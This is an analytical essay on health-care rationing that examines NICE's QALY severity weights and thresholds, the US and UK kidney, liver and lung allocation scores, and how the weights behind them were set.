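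The ethicists and decision experts are unlikely to have misunderstood the arithmetic. A lottery for the better test would also have been fair, since everyone would have had the same chance of getting it, and it would have saved 100 more lives. So people who chose the cheap test must have wanted everyone to get the same care, not just the same chance of it.

Health services don't simply maximize total health gains either. They provide kidney dialysis to everyone who needs it, even though Sinclair (2021), in *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, cites an estimate that a budget that buys 10 QALYs through dialysis could buy 1,197 through anti-smoking campaigns.

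### Why the same person gives both answers

Suppose a woman rates life with severe arthritis at 0.8 and life with a mild rash at 0.98. By her own ratings, curing one person of arthritis does as much good as curing ten of the rash. But when she has to choose whom to treat, she might put one arthritis patient ahead of 500 people with rashes.

She could give both answers without being confused, because the first question was about her own life and the second was about which patients have the stronger claim to help. If the first was a time trade-off, she may have given arthritis a high rating because she hates the idea of dying sooner, not because she thinks arthritis is mild. Participants in Damschroder and colleagues' study raised equality and discrimination far more often when they answered questions of the second kind.

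There is also a philosophical reason to treat the two questions differently. Many small pleasures can make up for a serious loss when the same person has both. But when eight people hear better and a ninth dies, the ninth gets no benefit from the others' better hearing.

A defender of the plain sum can reply that people accept small risks of death for small benefits all the time. If the nine people did not know which of them would die, choosing the hearing programme would give each of them a one-in-nine risk of death. Anyone who gives mild deafness a weight of 0.87 in a standard gamble should accept that risk, because the weight means accepting a risk of up to 13 per cent. Most people would surely refuse, which suggests that 0.87 is far too low. Some of the hostility to the plain sum is therefore hostility to bad weights. But the economics students in the 1996 experiment also rejected exchanges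 based on their own standard gambles, so better weights would probably not remove all of the hostility.

The Rosser/Kind index shows how much the question matters. Rosser and Kind asked 70 doctors, nurses, patients and others how many times more ill one patient was than another. They also told participants to imagine that their answers would decide how much money went to each condition, and encouraged them to change any answer they were uncomfortable with. Most health states received weights close to 1, so small improvements were worth very little compared with saving a life.

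Researchers can use this finding in two ways. They can ask every question with the consequences in view, so that the health-state weights include people's views on fairness. Or they can keep the weights as a measure of health alone and give extra weight to some patients' gains afterwards. England took the second approach, which at least lets critics see how much of a decision comes from health and how much from fairness.

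### The end-of-life weight

In the 2000s NICE repeatedly met public opposition when it turned down expensive cancer drugs. Sinclair describes a case from 2005, when local health officials in Stoke refused to pay for the breast cancer drug Herceptin. The health secretary questioned the decision, the officials gave in, and other local officials did the same.

In *Appraising life-extending, end of life treatments* (2009), NICE told its committees to consider paying more for some drugs for incurable illnesses. To qualify, a drug normally had to add at least three months of life for patients with less than 24 months to live. In practice the limit rose from £30,000 to £50,000 per QALY, which is the same as counting each QALY about 1.7 times.

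When NICE reviewed its methods, it found little evidence that the public valued extending life at the end more highly than other treatment, according to NICE's *Public dialogue on valuing health gains from treating severe conditions*. There was better evidence that people wanted priority for severe illness in general. NICE introduced the 2009 end-of-life weight in response to campaigns for particular drugs, and the people who object loudly to a refusal may not represent the public.

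Sinclair thinks that extra time near death can deserve priority because people need time to settle their affairs and say goodbye. On this view, an extra month matters most to those who have only just learned that they are dying. NICE did not account for this in its rule, which counted the 24 months from the decision about treatment, however long the patient had known.

### The severity modifier

In January 2022 NICE replaced the end-of-life weight with the severity modifier, which depends on how much future health an illness takes away. Wailoo (2024), in *A Guide to Calculating Severity Shortfall for NICE Evaluations*, gives two measures:

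absolute shortfall = QALYs expected without the illness − QALYs expected with it, under current care

proportional shortfall = absolute shortfall ÷ QALYs expected without the illness

| Weight on each QALY gained | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.85 | Below 12 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 |

If the two measures give different weights, the committee uses the higher one. Both count only future health, so 30 years of past illness do not affect the weight.

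Wailoo considers a group of patients with an average age of 62, a third of them women. Similar people in the general population can expect 11.96 QALYs, with future health discounted at 3.5 per cent a year. Suppose these patients have a cancer that leaves them 20 months to live at a quality-of-life weight of 0.75, or 1.25 QALYs. Their absolute shortfall is 10.71 QALYs, which is too low for any extra weight. Their proportional shortfall is 10.71 ÷ 11.96 = 0.90, so each QALY they gain counts as 1.2.

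This group could hardly have qualified on absolute shortfall, since they would lose only 11.96 QALYs even if they died immediately. Absolute shortfall matters more for the young. Wailoo imagines 20-year-olds who would live in full health to 80 without their illness, which halves their quality of life and kills them at 70. They lose 35 of their 60 QALYs, a proportional shortfall of only 0.58. Discounting reduces the absolute loss to about 13 QALYs, which still gets a weight of 1.2. Without discounting, the weight would be 1.7.

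The change made some cancer drugs harder to approve. The 62-year-olds would have met the end-of-life rule's limit on life expectancy, so a drug that extended their lives enough could have been given a weight of about 1.7 instead of 1.2. The charity Breast Cancer Now has criticised the modifier for this. But the modifier can help people whose illness severely reduces their quality of life without shortening their lives. The old rule excluded them.

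### A new threshold and new health-state values

Two further changes took effect in 2026. The threshold for new medicines rose in April, and in August NICE adopted the new British health-state weights. Suppose a drug for the 62-year-olds adds 0.5 QALYs and costs an extra £20,000, or £40,000 per QALY. Its prospects have changed three times:

| Rules | Cost per QALY | Weight | Cost per weighted QALY | Top of NICE's range |
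|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-life weight | £40,000 | 1.7 | £23,500 | £30,000 |
| Severity modifier, 2022 | £40,000 | 1.2 | £33,300 | £30,000 |
| New threshold, April 2026 | £40,000 | 1.2 | £33,300 | £35,000 |
| New health-state weights, August 2026 | £35,200 | 1.2 | £29,300 | £35,000 |

The last row assumes that the cost per QALY falls by 12 per cent, the median for cancer drugs when researchers recalculated 39 past decisions for NICE. For drugs that improved life without extending it, such as treatments for migraine and psoriasis, the cost per QALY rose by a median of 59 per cent. With that increase, a migraine drug that used to cost £22,000 per QALY would now cost about £35,000, and the new weights would have cancelled all the benefit of the higher threshold.

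The new weights tend to rate imperfect health more highly. As with the years in a wheelchair, this means that extending life with an illness counts for more and relieving the illness counts for less. NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out. It does not expect many refusals, because these drugs' gains were so small that a modest price cut could offset the change, and the 59 per cent comes from only 11 results. ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, reviewed 71 appraisals and was less confident that patients would keep access.

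The severity weights themselves will seldom change. *What is the impact of EQ-5D-5L vs 3L on NICE Severity Weights?* (Wailoo, Biz and Hernández Alava, 2026), a separate check of 57 decisions, found only two that received a lower weight. But the overall effect is odd, because NICE reduced the priority given to extending life at its end in 2022, and four years later new answers to questions about personal health partly reversed that change.

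Ministers announced the rise in the threshold in December 2025 as part of a trade deal with the United States, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025). NICE argues that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends, which is a fair answer to the complaint that the public did not choose the figure. It does not explain why the rise covers technology appraisals, which are mostly of medicines, but not yet NICE's other guidance. For now, the health service may pay more for a QALY from a new drug than for one from another kind of care.

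### Who chose the weights?

The public did not choose the weights of 1.2 and 1.7 either. NICE worked out the average weight that a set of past appraisals had received under the end-of-life rule. It then looked for cut-offs that would have produced the same average, as OHE explains. This kept the loss to other patients about the same, but it gave no evidence that people value a severely ill patient's QALY 1.7 times as much as someone else's.

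Surveys support giving priority to severe illness better than they support the modifier's specific weights. In *Societal perspective on access to publicly subsidised medicines*, Chim, Salkeld and colleagues (2017) asked 3,080 Australian adults to divide a drug budget between pairs of patient groups. Respondents favoured severe illness over moderate illness when everything else was equal, but gave more to the other group when the severely ill stood to gain much less from treatment. The modifier fits this pattern because it multiplies the health gain, so a drug that does little for severely ill people still scores low.

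*Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales* tested NICE's version directly, using person trade-off answers from 990 people, who gave severely ill patients more priority than NICE does at almost every level of severity. *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?*, which reports the same survey, puts the average cut-offs for "severe" and "very severe" at proportional shortfalls of about 50 and 65 per cent, compared with NICE's 85 and 95 per cent. The drug industry's trade body paid for the research, and lower cut-offs would help its members sell expensive drugs, so the survey should be repeated, though the funding is not a reason to dismiss it.

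It also found, less favourably for the industry, that the value people put on a QALY stopped rising once the shortfall passed 65 per cent. If that is right, the public sees no reason to raise the weight from 1.2 to 1.7 at 95 per cent, and a single higher weight starting at a much lower shortfall would fit their answers better.

NICE still adds up QALYs, but gives some of them extra weight for severity. Even a weight of 1.7 is small compared with what person trade-offs suggest. In the hearing example, it raises the value of saving the life from 40 to 68 QALYs, so it would take 14 cures to outweigh saving the life, instead of eight. The weight would not change the choice between screening tests, where everyone was equally at risk.

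NICE can reply that it had to choose some number, and that survey answers are too unstable to copy directly into a formula. Past spending was a reasonable starting guide, provided that NICE replaces it when better evidence arrives. NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026) says that a larger survey began its main phase in January and should report by the end of 2027.

### The patients who pay

When NICE approves a treatment, the health service must fund it but gets no extra money, so it has to cut other care. Patients who would benefit from a new drug can speak at NICE's meetings, but NICE can't invite the patients who will lose out, because nobody knows who they are.

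According to *NICE's new methods*, the drugs that NICE approved under the end-of-life rule between 2009 and 2011 gave cancer patients about 12,401 QALYs a year but caused other patients to lose between 18,330 and 27,496, or 1.5 to 2.2 for each QALY gained. If the cancer patients' QALYs are given a weight of 1.7, their gain counts as about 21,100, so the policy was worthwhile only if other patients lost less than that.

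The true loss may well have been higher. Both ends of the range correspond to about £550 million of spending, at £30,000 per QALY for the low end and £20,000 for the high end. But research cited in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue* suggests that ordinary NHS care produces a QALY for between £5,000 and £15,000. Even at £15,000, the same money would have bought about 36,700 QALYs, and only a weight of about 3 could have justified spending it on the cancer drugs.

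The higher NICE threshold raises the same problem. A trade-body report estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*), but nobody has a matching count of the patients who will lose.

Defenders of severity weights can argue that any priority for the worst off reduces the total health gain, and that people who want fairness accept this. This argument holds only if the people who lose out are less ill than those who benefit. NICE gives extra weight to the gains from new drugs but not to the losses elsewhere, where the health service might be cutting care for people who are just as ill.

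In 2025 NICE brought members of the public together to discuss severity, and 23 of them completed all four workshops. Many accepted extra weight for severe illness from the start. After learning that other patients would lose out as a result, many wanted NICE to use it rarely, for highly effective treatments. Most opposed it for drugs that extend the lives of older people near death. The group was too small to show how common these views are, but its responses suggest that surveys that leave out the loss to other patients may overstate support.

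### Jumps at the cut-offs

Participants also found the cut-offs arbitrary, and some asked why NICE did not use a sliding scale. For example, if current care gives the 62-year-olds 0.60 QALYs, their proportional shortfall is just under 0.95 and the weight is 1.2, but if it gives them 0.59, the weight is 1.7. With the threshold at £35,000, this difference of less than four days in full health raises the maximum the health service would pay for a gain of 0.5 QALYs from £21,000 to £29,750.

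Estimates of future health are nowhere near that precise, so a manufacturer close to a cut-off has an incentive to argue for slightly more pessimistic assumptions about current care. Wailoo says committees must use their judgement in such cases. Steps have one practical advantage, which is that most drugs are far enough from a cut-off that nobody needs to argue about the second decimal place. On a sliding scale, every small change would affect the price slightly, but no drug's approval would depend on a difference of four days.

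## Allocating kidneys and livers by predicted benefit

NICE's shortfall calculations compare the health that a group of patients can expect with and without an illness. Some organ allocation systems similarly compare life with and without a transplant for each person on the waiting list, and offer the organ first to the patient with the largest difference.

### From past patients to a place in the queue

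Statisticians start with past patients' ages, diagnoses, test results and survival times. They fit one survival model to people who were waiting for a transplant and another to people who had received one. When an organ becomes available, a computer runs each candidate's details through both models, along with facts about the donor. It subtracts the candidate's predicted survival without the transplant from their predicted survival with it, and ranks the candidates by the difference.

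Nobody can check the predicted benefit for any one patient, because each patient either gets the organ or doesn't. The predictions also go out of date. *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* reports that people aged 55 or older made up 33 per cent of American kidney candidates in 1999 and 55 per cent in 2021, and argues for recalculating the benefit with recent data.

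### Life years from transplant

Donated kidneys in the United States used to go mainly to whoever had waited longest. A committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, thought this wasted kidneys. Some kidneys that could have lasted for decades went to people with few years to live, while younger people received kidneys that soon failed, and they then needed another transplant.

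In 2007 the committee proposed ranking candidates for standard kidneys mainly by life years from transplant, or LYFT. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) defines it as follows:

LYFT = expected survival with this transplant − expected survival on dialysis

Each year on dialysis, including any after the transplanted kidney fails, counts as 0.8 of a year. The committee took this weight from two studies of patients' quality of life, published in 1996 and 1997.

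One of OPTN's examples is a 55-year-old with diabetes who can expect to live 4.0 years on dialysis or 7.6 years after a transplant. The unweighted gain is 3.6 years. If the new kidney lasted for the rest of the patient's life, weighting dialysis years at 0.8 would raise the gain to 7.6 − (0.8 × 4.0) = 4.4.

The weight allows for the unpleasantness of dialysis, but it also shifts priority between patients. It adds 0.2 to the benefit for every year of dialysis that a transplant replaces. The 55-year-old gains 0.8, and someone who could survive 15 years on dialysis would gain 3. The worse patients say dialysis is, the more priority the formula gives to those who could live longest on it.

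The ranking gave the most extra years of life of any system the committee had tried, but far fewer kidneys to older people. Patients also wanted their priority to rise as they waited. The 2008 version therefore combined LYFT with years on dialysis:

score = 0.8 × (1 − D) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8 × D) × years on dialysis + points for sensitisation

*D* rates the kidney on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is for kidneys likely to last longest. Sensitised patients have antibodies that rule out many donors. Suppose Ann would gain ten years from a transplant and has been on dialysis for one year, while Bill would gain four years and has been on dialysis for eight. Neither is sensitised.

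| Kidney | Ann | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Best quality (*D* = 0) | 8.2 | 4.8 |
| Poor quality (*D* = 0.8) | 2.4 | 7.4 |

For the best kidneys, one predicted year of extra life counts as much as four years already spent on dialysis. This ratio follows from the committee's decision to cap the share for LYFT at 80 per cent, not from a judgement about how much a long wait should matter. The committee set the cap because patients who could expect a kidney almost immediately might stop looking for a living donor, as had already happened with children after an earlier rule gave them priority.

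Simulations suggested that the share of kidneys going to people aged 18 to 34 would rise from 12.9 to 21.6 per cent, while the share going to people aged 50 to 64 would fall from 37.8 to 29.5 per cent. Opposition was strong at a public forum in St Louis in January 2009. Transplant centres also complained that a patient's rank could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so they would not know whose medical tests to keep up to date.

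### Matching by age

Forum participants suggested the much simpler method of matching donors and patients by age. The committee had already rejected a version of this method for ignoring illnesses such as diabetes, but it now returned to the idea. Under the plan in OPTN's *Kidney Transplantation Committee Update* (2011), 80 per cent of kidneys would go first to people within 15 years of the donor's age. The other 20 per cent, the kidneys likely to last longest, would go first to the patients likely to live longest.

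The plan drew 264 comments. Transplant professionals were more likely to support it than patients, their families or the general public. Many comments were about whether older people would still get kidneys. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist and physician, told Newsday that people in their 50s and 60s could live 20 more years with a good kidney and that the plan was "age discrimination". John Friedewald, who later chaired the committee, said the Justice Department had warned that age matching could be illegal, according to KFF Health News' *Kidney Sharing System May Change To Better Accomodate Older Patients*.

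LYFT had depended on age too, and would have cost older patients more. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (2013) compares the options:

| Option | Extra life years | Share of transplants to people over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT with national sharing | 34,026 | 10% |
| LYFT | 25,794 | 29% |
| Age matching and longevity matching | 15,223 | 46% |
| Age matching | 14,044 | 45% |
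| Longevity matching for the top fifth | 8,380 | 52% |

The committee chose the last option, which gave up two-thirds of the life years that LYFT alone would have added. The table makes this trade-off unusually clear, but no survival model could have determined which row was fairest.

### The compromise of 2014

Under the final rules, the 20% of kidneys likely to last longest go to certain priority groups, such as children and highly sensitised patients, and then to the 20% of adults likely to live longest. A formula estimates each adult's survival from age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. Waiting time remains the main factor for other kidneys.

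Age is no longer a dividing line, but its effect is nearly as sharp:

| Age | Share who qualify for the top fifth |
|---|---|
| 18–25 | 96.7% |
| 26–35 | 80.6% |
| 36–45 | 43.8% |
| 46–55 | 10.1% |
| 56 and over | 0% |

Eidelson (2013) notes that critics accused this plan of age discrimination as well. OPTN can reply that the formula considers health, since a 25-year-old with diabetes who has not started dialysis gets about the same score as a 44-year-old without diabetes. Still, no one over 55 was healthy enough to qualify.

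The score also leaves out half of the original subtraction, because it estimates how long people will live after a transplant but not how long they would live without one. In 2008 the committee had rejected a ranking based on survival after transplant because it ignored medical urgency. *Fixing a Mismatch* gives the example of a 27-year-old with diabetes, two failed transplants and eight years on dialysis, who gets the same score as a 64-year-old who has never needed dialysis. Although their survival after a transplant may well be similar, it is unlikely to be the same without one.

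The predictions are only moderately accurate. OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) implies that the score correctly predicts which of two recipients will live longer in about 69 per cent of pairs. Using every available factor would raise this only to about 71 per cent. The committee thought this was good enough to separate two broad groups, but it is a weak basis for deciding between people on either side of the line dividing them.

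The committee had dropped LYFT and age matching after earlier public comment, but it changed only details after the last round. Sixteen comments questioned the survival score, but the committee kept it unchanged. It agreed to require special consent only for the kidneys most likely to fail, and to let hospitals set their own antibody limits for some transplants across blood groups. It refused to limit the credit for time on dialysis before joining the list, because a limit would have harmed minority patients most.

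The rules took effect in December 2014. Transplants then rose among very highly sensitised patients and Black patients, and fewer of the longest-lasting kidneys went to older people, as the committee had intended. The committee also wanted surgeons to use more of the kidneys they often discard, but Stewart, Wilk and Klassen concluded in *KAS Turns Four* that the system had not achieved this.

### Britain's Transplant Benefit Score

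Britain went further with livers. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that livers used to go to the transplant centre for the donor's area, which chose among its patients by need. A working group formed in 2013 was instructed to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that ranking by benefit did better in simulations than the existing system.

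Since March 2018, most livers from brain-dead donors have gone to the adult with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. The score is the patient's expected survival over the next five years with the liver on offer, minus their expected survival over that time without it. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, built the original waiting-list model from 4,827 registrations between 2006 and 2012.

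The five-year limit has a large effect on the ranking. Here is a simplified case with two invented patients:

| | Aged 30 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years expected without a transplant | 2 | 0.7 |
| Years expected with a transplant | 40 | 12 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 38 | 11.3 |
| Gain over five years | 3 | 4.3 |

The younger patient gains more than three times as much over a lifetime. But the score counts only five of that patient's 40 years after a transplant, then subtracts the two expected without one. It also credits the older patient with five years, but subtracts only 0.7. With these figures, the 65-year-old stays ahead unless the five-year limit is extended beyond about 13 years.

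The American kidney committee had noticed the same problem. It tested limits of 10 to 30 years and found that shorter limits favoured patients who would die soon without a transplant, while longer ones favoured those who could live longest with one. It decided against any limit because kidney recipients often live a long time.

### What the limit did to younger patients

Researchers later ran the British score on the records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, adding synthetic data where necessary. Older and younger patients were equally ill on the standard British measure of liver disease, with a median of 56 in both groups, but their benefit scores were very different:

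| Median, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Five years is 1,826 days, so both groups' predicted survival after a transplant is close to the maximum. Nearly all the difference between their scores comes from predicted survival without a transplant. A score designed to combine need with benefit therefore ranks these two groups almost entirely by need.

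Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer even when their disease severity score was below 49, the minimum for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a severity score above 60. The severity scores used in the United States and by Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs, did not favour either age group.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger people seem unable to get a liver however ill they are. The Edinburgh figures support the milder claim that many have to become much more ill than older people before they get one, which is still a serious disadvantage. Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people* reports that before 2018, patients aged 26 to 39 waited about 40 days longer than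 those over 60. The gap later grew to 156 days.

NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that difficult decisions have to be made and that the scheme is saving lives (BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*). It has a good case, because short-term deaths on the waiting list fell after the scheme began and the death rate became about equal across age groups. The scheme made allocation fairer if fairness means an equal chance of surviving the wait, but less fair if it means giving everyone a chance to reach old age.

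Patients with liver cancer often have livers that still work fairly well, so the danger comes from the tumour growing or spreading, which ordinary liver tests can miss. The score includes the size and number of their tumours and a blood marker for cancer, but by 2020 the scheme's monitoring committee was worried about the number of offers these patients were getting, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) criticised the score's results and argued that patients and doctors should be able to understand how such a system reaches its decisions.

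NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score's estimates in October 2022. Its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), in force since October 2025, still ranks most adults by predicted need and benefit. Some patients with unusual forms of liver disease are instead ranked by waiting time, and a random draw sends them about 10 per cent of the livers that reach this stage, roughly their share of new registrations. The policy reserves no similar share for young adults.

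Lengthening the limit would make the predictions less certain, and a long enough limit would put older patients at the back of the queue instead.

### The race adjustment

American kidney allocation also had an error that was much easier to correct. Adults who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time once their kidney function falls to 20 millilitres a minute or less. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For years the standard formulas raised the estimate for Black patients, because Black participants in the studies behind the formulas had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function.

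One widely used formula multiplied Black patients' estimated kidney function by 1.159. This raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9, which was too high for the patient to begin accruing waiting time for a transplant, although a non-Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test result could begin that day.

In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a formula for estimating kidney function without race, and in 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) banned race-based estimates. From January 2023 it also told hospitals to find Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier and to restore the waiting time they had lost. By spring 2024 more than 14,000 people had received extra time, about two years on average. Under the 2014 rules each year of waiting is worth one point, so the extra time moved many of them well up the queue.

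OPTN's rule measured the start of the wait wrongly for one group, but hospitals could work out the right date from old blood tests. OPTN could therefore correct the error without changing its view that people who have waited longer deserve priority.

OPTN had been inconsistent about race in its formulas. In 2008 the committee left patients' race out of LYFT because hospitals might not record it reliably, yet it included donors' race in its measure of kidney quality. The 2012 version of that measure rated a kidney from a Black donor as about 20 per cent more likely to fail than an otherwise identical one. A 2024 review, *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, still lists race among the inputs. OPTN removed it later that year.

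Old blood tests could show when a patient's wait should have begun, but deciding how many years of a young person's future ought to count takes a value judgment that no medical record can supply. For British liver patients, that judgment was built into the five-year limit, which looked like a detail of the survival model. NHS Blood and Transplant discusses the principles behind its policies with patient groups every year. It could have made the question answerable for them by asking them to choose between a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old, given the predicted years for each.

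## Setting the weights in US organ allocation scores

The five-year limit in the British liver score was a decision about fairness made without asking patients. OPTN began its redesign of the American lung allocation rules by asking patients, professionals and the public how much each criterion should count. It then simulated the effects of their answers and adjusted the weights. OPTN introduced the new score in March 2023 and has revised it twice since.

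### From classes of patients to one score

Under the old rules, a computer sorted lung patients into 36 classes before it compared them individually. Within 250 nautical miles, patients with the donor's blood type came ahead of patients whose type was compatible but not identical. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, point out that a patient with a compatible blood type 251 miles away could not rank above one with an identical type 249 miles away, no matter how much sicker the first patient was.

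The composite allocation score replaced the classes with a single weighted sum of each patient's ratings. The original 2023 weights, which differed slightly from today's, were 25 each for urgency and expected survival after a transplant, 20 for being under 18, and 10 for being near the donor. Blood type, immune sensitivity, height and having donated an organ had weights of 5 each.

The old classes had implied weights too. Researchers estimated them for OPTN by finding the points system that best reproduced the old ranking of patients. For adult donors, distance made up 81 per cent of the score, medical priority 10 per cent, blood type 5 per cent and age 4 per cent. Probably nobody had meant distance to count for so much, but the rules sorted patients by distance first.

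### Comparing criteria two at a time

OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty devised in the 1970s, to find out what weights people wanted. Participants say which criterion in each pair is more important and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

Suppose a participant says that urgency is three times as important as survival after a transplant and five times as important as nearness to the donor. She also says that survival is three times as important as nearness. Each row of the table compares one criterion with those across the top:

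| | Urgency | Survival | Nearness | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 64% |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Nearness | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 10% |

The geometric mean for urgency is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5. Dividing each of the three means by their total, 3.87, gives the weights.

Her answers don't quite fit together. If urgency counts three times as much as survival, and survival three times as much as nearness, then urgency should count nine times as much as nearness, but she said five. Saaty's consistency check measures the gap:

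1. Multiply each number in a row by the weight of the criterion at the top of its column, add the results, and divide by the row's own weight. The average over the three rows is 3.04. Perfectly consistent answers would give 3, the number of criteria.
2. Calculate the consistency index, (3.04 − 3) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.02.
3. Divide by 0.58, the average index for tables of this size filled in at random. The result is about 0.03.

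Saaty accepted consistency ratios up to 0.10. If the respondent had called urgency and nearness equally important, the ratio would have been 0.48, and an analyst should have asked her to reconsider her comparisons.

### Problems with the method

Critics of the process often cite rank reversal, which can occur when analysts use the process to compare the options as well as the criteria. Suppose patient X does four times as well as Y on one criterion, Y does three times as well as X on another, and the two criteria have equal weight. The process divides each criterion between the patients in proportion to how well they do, and X leads by 0.525 to 0.475. If a third patient identical to X joins the list, the shares must still add up to 1, so X falls to 0.32 and Y to 0.36. Y now leads, although neither patient has changed. OPTN avoided this by using the process only to weight the criteria. Each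 patient's ratings come from fixed scales, so adding a patient can't reverse the order of two others.

OPTN had more trouble with the question itself, because whether urgency matters more than distance depends on how much urgency and how much distance are being compared. In the formula, a weight is the number of points a patient gains by moving from the bottom of a rating scale to the top, but participants in the lung exercise compared the criteria in general terms and could each imagine a different range. The consistency check can't detect this, because a participant's answers can be consistent even if they assume a different range from the formula's.

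The lung committee saw the difficulty when staff converted the weights into exchange rates. Under the old rules, one day less of expected survival without a transplant offset 1.2 nautical miles of extra distance from the donor. Under the participants' weights it offset 27 miles, and under the committee's own weights 47. According to minutes from OPTN (2020), one member found the distance figures unsettling and said they would have answered differently if they had seen numbers beforehand.

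Staff had considered asking people to choose between detailed patient scenarios, but thought this worked less well with patients. Some patients still found the simpler exercise stressful and felt they were playing God.

### Who answered, and what they wanted

The lung exercise drew 196 responses in 2020. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44 per cent of respondents, patients and their families 31 per cent, and the general public and others 5 per cent, according to separate minutes from OPTN (2020). Only about ten respondents were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived around Washington, DC, because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

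When members asked whether the sample was large enough, staff replied that the exercise was not an opinion survey and that informed answers mattered more than the number of participants. This is a fair defence of using the participants' written comments, but it works less well for the weights, because an average depends on whose answers it includes.

Most groups ranked children and survival after a transplant near the top, and nearness and previous donors near the bottom. But staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked previous donors first and gave nearness more weight than the other groups did.

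| | Old rules | Committee's answers | Participants' answers | 2023 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the donor | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Urgency, as a share of urgency plus survival | 67% | 75% | about 50% | 50% |

The weights in the final score stayed close to the participants' answers, with one clear exception. Participants had given previous donation a weight of about 12 per cent, but in an informal poll ten of 15 committee members wanted to drop the criterion. The committee settled on 5 per cent, reasoning that previous donors very rarely need a lung and that a higher weight would leave less for other criteria.

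### What the simulations changed

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, or SRTR, which analyses transplant data for the government, simulated four sets of weights and then six more. Miller and Alcorn give these results, among others:

| | Old rules | Equal weights, nearness 10% | Equal weights, nearness 20% | Urgency doubled, nearness 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 435 | 260 | 280 | 231 |
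| Recipients who died within two years | 23.4% | 23.4% | 24.1% | 23.7% |
| Median distance, nautical miles | 195 | 353 | 236 | 345 |
| Lungs likely to travel by air | 81% | 79% | 69% | 78% |

Most members of the lung committee had preferred to favour urgency, and doubling its weight gave the fewest predicted deaths on the waiting list. But when SRTR counted deaths before and after transplants together, the total was lowest with equal weights for urgency and survival after a transplant, and nearness at 10 per cent. The committee chose that version. Oregon's commissioners had adjusted their 2006 weights until the list looked right to them, whereas the lung committee could also compare predicted deaths.

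The committee made a larger change, which isn't visible in the weights, when it replaced one-year survival after a transplant with five-year survival. It had good reasons, since nearly all recipients survive the first year and some participants had asked for a longer view. But five-year survival received a quarter of the points even though participants had judged only one-year survival and nobody had asked them to compare five-year survival with anything.

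Equal weights also did not give the two criteria equal influence. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,803 adults on the list in 2023. Their predicted survival after a transplant ranged from 859 to 1,740 days out of a possible 1,826, worth between 11.8 and 23.8 points. Urgency could earn a patient from zero to about 24 points. But the median patient could expect to live 329 of the next 365 days without a transplant, and the steep urgency curve gave that patient only 0.4 points. Urgency therefore had a large effect on the scores of the sickest patients but added almost nothing to those of the healthier half of the list.

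### Deaths, transplants and blood group O

*Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) compared the score's first year with the year before. The transplant rate rose by 16 per cent, from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting. The rate at which patients died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 29 per cent, from 24 to 17. The simulations had correctly predicted fewer deaths but wrongly predicted a slightly lower transplant rate.

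The fall in deaths is large and in the direction the committee wanted, but a comparison of two years can't separate the effect of the score from that of other changes, such as the number of donors. The fall does not seem to have come with worse outcomes for recipients, since six-month survival after a transplant did not change, according to HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*. Five-year survival will not be known for years.

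One group lost out at first. In the score's first three months, transplants for patients with blood group O fell from 308 to 276, while transplants for every other blood group rose. Group O patients can generally take only group O lungs, but patients of any group can take those lungs. The old rules had protected them by favouring patients with the donor's own blood type. The new score removed this protection and gave them extra points instead, but far too few:

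| Blood group | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

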